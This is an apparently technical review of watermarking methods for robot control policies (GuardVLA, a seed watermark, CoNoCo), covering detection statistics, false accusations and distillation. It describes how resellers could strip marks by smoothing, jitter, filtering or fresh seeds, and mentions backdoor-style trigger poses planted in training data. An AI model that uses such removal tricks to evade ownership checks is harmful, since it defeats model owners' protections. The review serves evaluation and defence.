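To test a suspect model, the verifier first checks that the model can still do its tasks. The verifier then swaps in the substitute projector, puts the classifier in place of the part that produces actions, and runs 50 trials per task. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the label "marked". The success rates in the table below are averages over four LIBERO suites.

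| Model | Success, clean | Success, marked | Score of marked models | Highest score of any other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 96.1% | 99.7% to 100% | 0.60% |
| VLA-Adapter | 95.2% | 96.0% | 99.9% to 100% | 0.50% |
| π0.5 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 0.03% |

The mark also survived further training. Sun and colleagues marked a model on LIBERO-10 and fine-tuned it on unmarked data from LIBERO-Spatial until it succeeded in about 99% of attempts. The score stayed close to 100% throughout, and also when they fine-tuned a marked model to use one camera view instead of two.

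They then tried to remove the mark from an OpenVLA-OFT model that succeeded 96.8% of the time. Reducing each weight to four bits lowered the success rate to 86.4%, and training the model directly against the detector lowered it to 86.6%. The score remained at 100% in both cases.

These results leave some doubt about what the classifier recognises. Without the substitute projector, Sun and colleagues' classifier gave a score of 98% to an official model that had never been marked. Adding the projector reduced the score to 0.01%, but the error shows that a detector can separate the models it was trained on almost perfectly and still wrongly flag an unmarked one.

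Their rule for limiting false accusations is not enough, because it sets the threshold from many scores of just one clean model and one noise model. A thousand more scores from the same two models would provide little information about a third company's model. The main results contain 18 scores for clean and noise models, all low. Even if those came from 18 new, independent models, a true false-accusation rate of 15% would still produce no errors about 5% of the time.

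An owner can mark demonstrations instead of a model. *State Backdoor* (2026) marks them by putting the robot in a secret pose in some training episodes. Policies trained on the data then respond to that pose in a recognisable way, although the response weakens as fine-tuning continues. Like a membership test, such a mark is evidence that someone trained on the data, not that they copied a policy.

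### A mark in the random seed

A flow-matching policy begins each action chunk with a random vector, the seed, and turns it into movements. Liu, Liu and colleagues replace some of these seeds with

*z*′ = √(1 − β²) *z* + β*r*,

where *z* is ordinary noise and *r* is a noise-like vector calculated from the owner's secret key, the episode's identifier and the chunk's position. The strength β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.6, a random value of 1 and a keyed value of −0.5 give 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the mixture varies exactly as much as ordinary noise.

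The key also determines which chunks to mark, at most five per episode. Someone without the key should see only ordinary random variation, but the experiments may not fully meet this condition. Liu, Liu and colleagues set β to 1, so the marked seeds contained no fresh noise. They describe the keyed vector as four tones between 1 and 2 Hz, which form a regular pattern, but they assume independent random numbers when they argue that the mark is invisible.

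The verifier never sees the seed and has to infer it from the robot's commands. This is difficult because π0.5 outputs 32 numbers per step and a single-arm robot uses only seven. The verifier runs the owner's own model on the same images and instruction, starts from a guessed seed and adjusts it to minimise

‖predicted commands − recorded commands‖² / 2σ² + λ‖*z*‖²/2.

The first term favours seeds that reproduce the recorded movement, and the second rules out seeds that ordinary noise would rarely produce. The balance between them depends on σ and λ.

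The verifier then multiplies the recovered seed by the keyed vector, number by number, and adds up the products. A large total means the two match. To judge what counts as large, the verifier does the same with 32 decoy keys. If the owner's key scores 14 and the decoys average 5 with a standard deviation of 6, the calibrated score is (14 − 5)/6 = 1.5. One such score proves little, since an unmarked policy would exceed it about 7% of the time if its scores follow a bell curve.

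### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose each episode's calibrated score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for unmarked policies and 1 for marked ones. Over *n* independent episodes, a marked policy's total score averages *n*, but its standard deviation is only √*n*. To limit false accusations to 1% of unmarked policies, the verifier accuses only if the total exceeds 2.33√*n*.

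| Episodes | Total needed at 1% false accusations | Marked policies caught | Caught at 0.01% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 37% | 4% |
| 16 | 9.3 | 95% | 61% |
| 36 | 14.0 | 99.99% | 99% |

With more episodes, the verifier can accuse fewer innocent suspects and catch more copies, but only by adding up the scores from all the episodes. A verifier who accuses whenever any one of 16 episodes passes the single-episode threshold would accuse 15% of innocent suspects.

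Pooling also magnifies small biases. Suppose innocent policies average 0.1 instead of 0, perhaps because their motions happen to resemble the keyed pattern. The rate of false accusations then rises from 1.3% with one episode to 2.7% with 16 and 9% with 100, while the verifier still believes it is 1%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found more false positives than intended in one of their four tests. They tested unmarked LingBot-VA, a world-action model, on RoboTwin's two-armed tasks, using a threshold meant to give 1% false positives. The actual rate was 2.0% with one episode and 2.4% with 16. They attribute the excess to natural correlations in the robot's motion that weakly match the keyed pattern. Verifiers should therefore measure false positives on unmarked policies as well as with decoy keys.

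### Detection and removal in the seed watermark

The next table shows the main results. Its last two columns give the share of marked policies that the verifier caught with 16 episodes and a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The "After tampering" column averages this share over three changes to the commands at standard strength: clipping large movements, smoothing, and adding random jitter.

| Model and tasks | Success, unmarked to marked | AUC, one episode | Caught | Caught after tampering |
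|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-10 | 94% to 96% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | 57% to 53% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 96% to 96% | 0.90 | 100% | 84% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 50% to 57% | 0.85 | 100% | 100% |

The averages obscure how easily the mark can be removed from π0.5 on LIBERO-10. With the strongest smoothing, the verifier detected only 2% of marked policies using 16 episodes and 9% using 64. With the strongest jitter, it detected 5% and 17%. The robot still succeeded about 95% of the time, so a reseller could tamper with the policy in this way with almost no loss of performance.

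Delaying the commands works less well. A delay of one step reduced detection from 100% to 28%, but detection returned to 100% when the verifier also tried shifting the recording in time.

The mark remained detectable after the owner fine-tuned the marked models. Removing 30% of the weights in the action-generating part of π0.5 reduced detection on RoboTwin to 56% with 16 episodes, but it returned to 100% with 64 episodes.

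An owner can also give each customer a different key to find out whose copy a reseller is using. With 33 possible keys and 16 episodes, the right key always scored highest. One episode was enough for LingBot-VA, but for π0.5 the right key then scored highest only 44% of the time on LIBERO-10 and 23% on RoboTwin.

### Reading a mark from film

CoNoCo is designed for an owner who can only watch the suspect's robot. It applies to policies that add random variation to each action:

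*a* = μ(*o*) + Σ(*o*) *W*,

where μ(*o*) is the action that the policy prefers for observation *o*, Σ(*o*) sets the size of the variation and *W* is noise. Normally the noise at each step is independent of the last. CoNoCo uses noise that rises and falls within a secret range of frequencies, following a pattern calculated from a key. If a robot's speed normally varies by 3 cm/s, it still does. At any single moment the marked action has the same probabilities as before, and only the rhythm over time carries the mark.

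The verifier tracks the robot in the film, estimates its speed and compares that speed with the keyed pattern. The film's frame rate differs from the policy's, so the verifier stretches the pattern to many possible rates and keeps the best match. An extension also estimates when the recording began.

The robot's body complicates the comparison by weakening and delaying each vibration. Amir and colleagues therefore use coherency, which works like a correlation at a single frequency:

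|*C*(*f*)| = |*S*ₓᵧ(*f*)| / √(*S*ₓₓ(*f*) *S*ᵧᵧ(*f*)).

Here *x* is the keyed pattern and *y* is the filmed motion. *S*ₓₓ and *S*ᵧᵧ measure how strongly each varies at frequency *f*, and *S*ₓᵧ measures how consistently they vary together. If the body always halves a vibration and delays it by a tenth of a second, the coherency is still 1.

Other motion and camera noise lower the coherency, |*C*|. If *R* is the power of the mark divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, then |*C*|² = *R*/(*R* + 1). When the mark has a quarter of the power of everything else, the coherency is √0.2, or about 0.45. Doubling the size of the mark's variations quadruples their power and raises the coherency to about 0.71. A policy that needs precise movements can tolerate less of an increase.

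The real-robot test used RoboMasters, small wheeled robots that drove to random points on a floor. Amir and colleagues made 40 marked and 40 unmarked recordings of 50 seconds each with a motion-capture system, which tracks a robot using several cameras. They also recorded simulated robots, including an inverted pendulum and a two-legged runner, from ordinary camera views. Detection was close to perfect in both settings, and marking a policy changed its performance little. Detection needed about 1,000 policy steps in most tasks.

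In all the camera tests, the robot stayed in full view of a fixed camera. A robot arm that reaches into a cupboard or blocks the camera's view of its gripper would be harder to track. None of the tests included a VLA.

*Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (Chang, Amir and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to policies without random variation by adding a little noise, and used the marks to send messages. Four RoboMaster robots together transmitted eight bits in ten seconds, and the decoder recovered every message from motion-capture data in 20 runs. With the wrong key, it did no better than guessing.

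Chang and colleagues also measured how much hiding the mark harms performance in a simulated navigation task, where guessing would decode 12.5% of messages. An attacker who knew the secret frequencies and filtered them out reduced correct decoding from 100% to 22.5%, while the robot's average distance from its goal rose by 4.3%. Adding random noise five times as strong as the mark reduced decoding to 16.5% and increased the distance by only 0.5%. They call filtering the more practical attack because noise distorts the commands much more. But an attacker who cares only about reaching the goal would choose noise, which also requires no knowledge of the frequencies. Noise would be a worse choice for a robot that must move precisely, such as one that inserts plugs.

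### If someone steals the checkpoint

GuardVLA is best suited to detecting a stolen checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights, because its mark is in the weights and survives fine-tuning. The seed watermark and CoNoCo put the mark in random numbers supplied while the model runs, so a thief who has the bare weights can remove the mark by supplying ordinary random numbers instead. Liu, Liu and colleagues let an attacker edit the weights, but the model in that test still used the owner's keyed seeds.

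GuardVLA is difficult for an owner to use because it requires access to the suspected copy. The suspect has to let the verifier run the model's vision and language parts with a projector from outside the model, which few would do without a court order or a contract that requires it. The suspect could also hand over a different model, so an auditor would need to check that the tested model produces the same actions as the one on the robots.

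With that much access, comparing the weights may be simpler. After brief fine-tuning, a stolen model should still be much closer to the owner's weights than an independent model would be. If both companies started from the same open model, the auditor should compare only the changes each made to it. GuardVLA's advantage is that neither side has to disclose its full weights.

### If someone resells the service

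A reseller who passes customers' queries to the owner's model never has the weights. The seed watermark is designed for this case, because the owner's software still chooses the seeds. The verifier needs an authorised test of the suspect's robot, a record of its commands and the identifiers of the episodes. The reseller can still evade detection through strong smoothing, at least with π0.5.

If the model runs on the owner's computers, the verifier could first place an unusual object in front of the suspect's robot and search the owner's logs for an image of it, which is easier than checking for the watermark. If the image turns up, the owner also knows whose account sent it. The watermark is more useful when the model is in a sealed package on a customer's premises that sends no logs back.

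CoNoCo could reveal a resold service without the reseller's cooperation if the owner's software adds the keyed variation, but the reseller could still filter the commands before the robot carries them out. GuardVLA can help only if the reseller can expose the model's internal parts, which a reseller who only forwards queries does not have.

### If someone trains a surrogate

A surrogate has its own weights and random number source, so a mark can carry over from the target only as a pattern in the target's actions that the surrogate learns during training.

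Of the three groups, only Liu, Liu and colleagues tested whether a student trained on a marked policy's actions inherits the mark. They kept the images in a set of demonstrations, replaced the recorded actions with those of a marked π0.5, and fine-tuned a student on the result. When the student ran with ordinary seeds, the detector's AUC was 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. A similar test on LingBot-VA gave 0.508. The mark vanished because the effect of the keyed seeds was indistinguishable from random variation in the student's training data, and the student learned to produce its own variation.

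They then made a mark that a student could learn. They prepared a table of 20, 80 or 160 fixed changes to the seed and used the robot's current posture to select one, so the same posture always pushed the action in the same direction. Students learned part of this pattern, and detection had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.87. But an attacker can find a repeatable pattern more easily, and a table of 160 entries allows far fewer distinct marks than a secret key does.

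Sun and colleagues report that GuardVLA's mark survived distillation with a score of 100%, but by default their student began as a copy of the marked model, with the mark already in its weights, and trained for only 400 steps. This resembles light retraining of a stolen checkpoint, so it does not show that a newly trained surrogate would inherit the mark. Amir and colleagues discuss distillation without testing it and accept that it may remove their mark. They argue that collecting enough data would be expensive, but this argument is weaker when the copier is a customer with a working robot.

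Work on other models supports the same conclusion. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) put one mark in an image classifier's scores and another in its internal features. Student models trained to imitate either the scores or the features inherited only the mark in the one they imitated. GuardVLA's mark affects internal features and is meant to leave the actions unchanged, so there is no obvious reason why a student trained on the actions would acquire it.

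Watermarks in language models pass more readily to student models. In *MarkTune* (2025), a student trained on a watermarked model's token probabilities inherited much of the watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) found that students inherit frequent patterns more strongly, but also that an attacker can cancel the watermark afterwards. A robot provider that returns only actions gives students less to imitate than one that also returns probabilities. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026), a paper on software agents, warns that distillation easily smooths out subtle shifts in probabilities.

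The table summarises how each method would fare. "Untested" means that nobody has tried it on a newly trained student.

| Method | Stolen checkpoint | Resold service | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardVLA | Works in tests, with access to model parts | Needs parts that a reseller may not have | Untested, and inheritance is unlikely |
| Seed watermark | Fails if the thief supplies new seeds | Works in tests, except after strong smoothing or jitter | Detection falls to chance |
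| CoNoCo | Fails if the thief supplies new noise | Plausible if nobody alters the commands | Untested |

### False claims of ownership

An owner may also falsely claim that a model was copied. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a dishonest accuser can prepare inputs that make many independent image classifiers give the same wrong answer, then present that answer as a secret mark. The attack worked against every verification scheme tested in the paper and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

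Registering the evidence early does not prevent this fraud. The accuser can deposit a time-stamped record of the inputs before the victim's model exists, because the inputs also work on models trained later. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same trick with fingerprints and, as a defence, proposes fingerprints that target a specific response chosen in advance.

GuardVLA may be vulnerable to a version of this, since the accuser supplies both the projector and the classifier. One classifier gave an official clean model a score of 98% by accident, but a dishonest accuser could train one like it deliberately. A judge should therefore test the detector on independent models that the accuser has never seen.

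With the seed watermark, a dishonest accuser could try many keys on the suspect's recordings and report the best result. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the threshold that one wrong key in 1,000 passes, so someone who tries 1,000 keys has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. The true key scored 38.6 on average, far above this threshold of 11.8, so the owner could use a stricter one. They estimate that one wrong key in a billion would pass a threshold of 23.1, but this extends a fitted bell curve far beyond what they measured. A simpler precaution is to deposit the key before anyone records the suspect.

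An accuser could also film their own marked robot and claim it was the suspect's. Chang and colleagues note that replayed footage of a marked robot still decodes as valid, and that the key does not identify who sent the message.

### Evidence for a court or a customer

As with a membership test, a court would need the false positive rate. The judge could estimate it by training several independent policies for the same job and scoring them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that a threshold just above the highest score of an independent policy makes false claims easier, while one as high as the lowest score among known copies lets a thief escape by weakening the mark slightly. They consider the average score of both groups a more sensible threshold, and say the judge should set it before receiving any claim.

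A longer hidden message can let the owner calculate the chance of a coincidental match. Karim and colleagues used 64 random bits. An unrelated model should match about 32 of them, and it would match 50 or more only about once in 280,000 tests. These figures hold only if the owner chose the bits at random and nothing about the suspect model depended on them. GuardVLA's six bits could not provide evidence this strong even if the verifier read them perfectly, because a random guess matches all six once in 64 times.

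Even a genuine match does not prove theft. If an owner publishes a marked model under an open licence, any model legally fine-tuned from it may test positive. The court also needs the licence, the date of the alleged copying and some account of how the suspect got the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on their method in legal settings, because its guarantees come from experiments rather than cryptographic proof.

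A factory about to buy a robot policy will want to know whether a rival could later claim that the seller copied it. A negative watermark test would offer little reassurance, since a surrogate trained to imitate another policy may carry no watermark. The factory would learn more from the seller's training records, and it could ask the seller to accept liability if those records turn out to be false.
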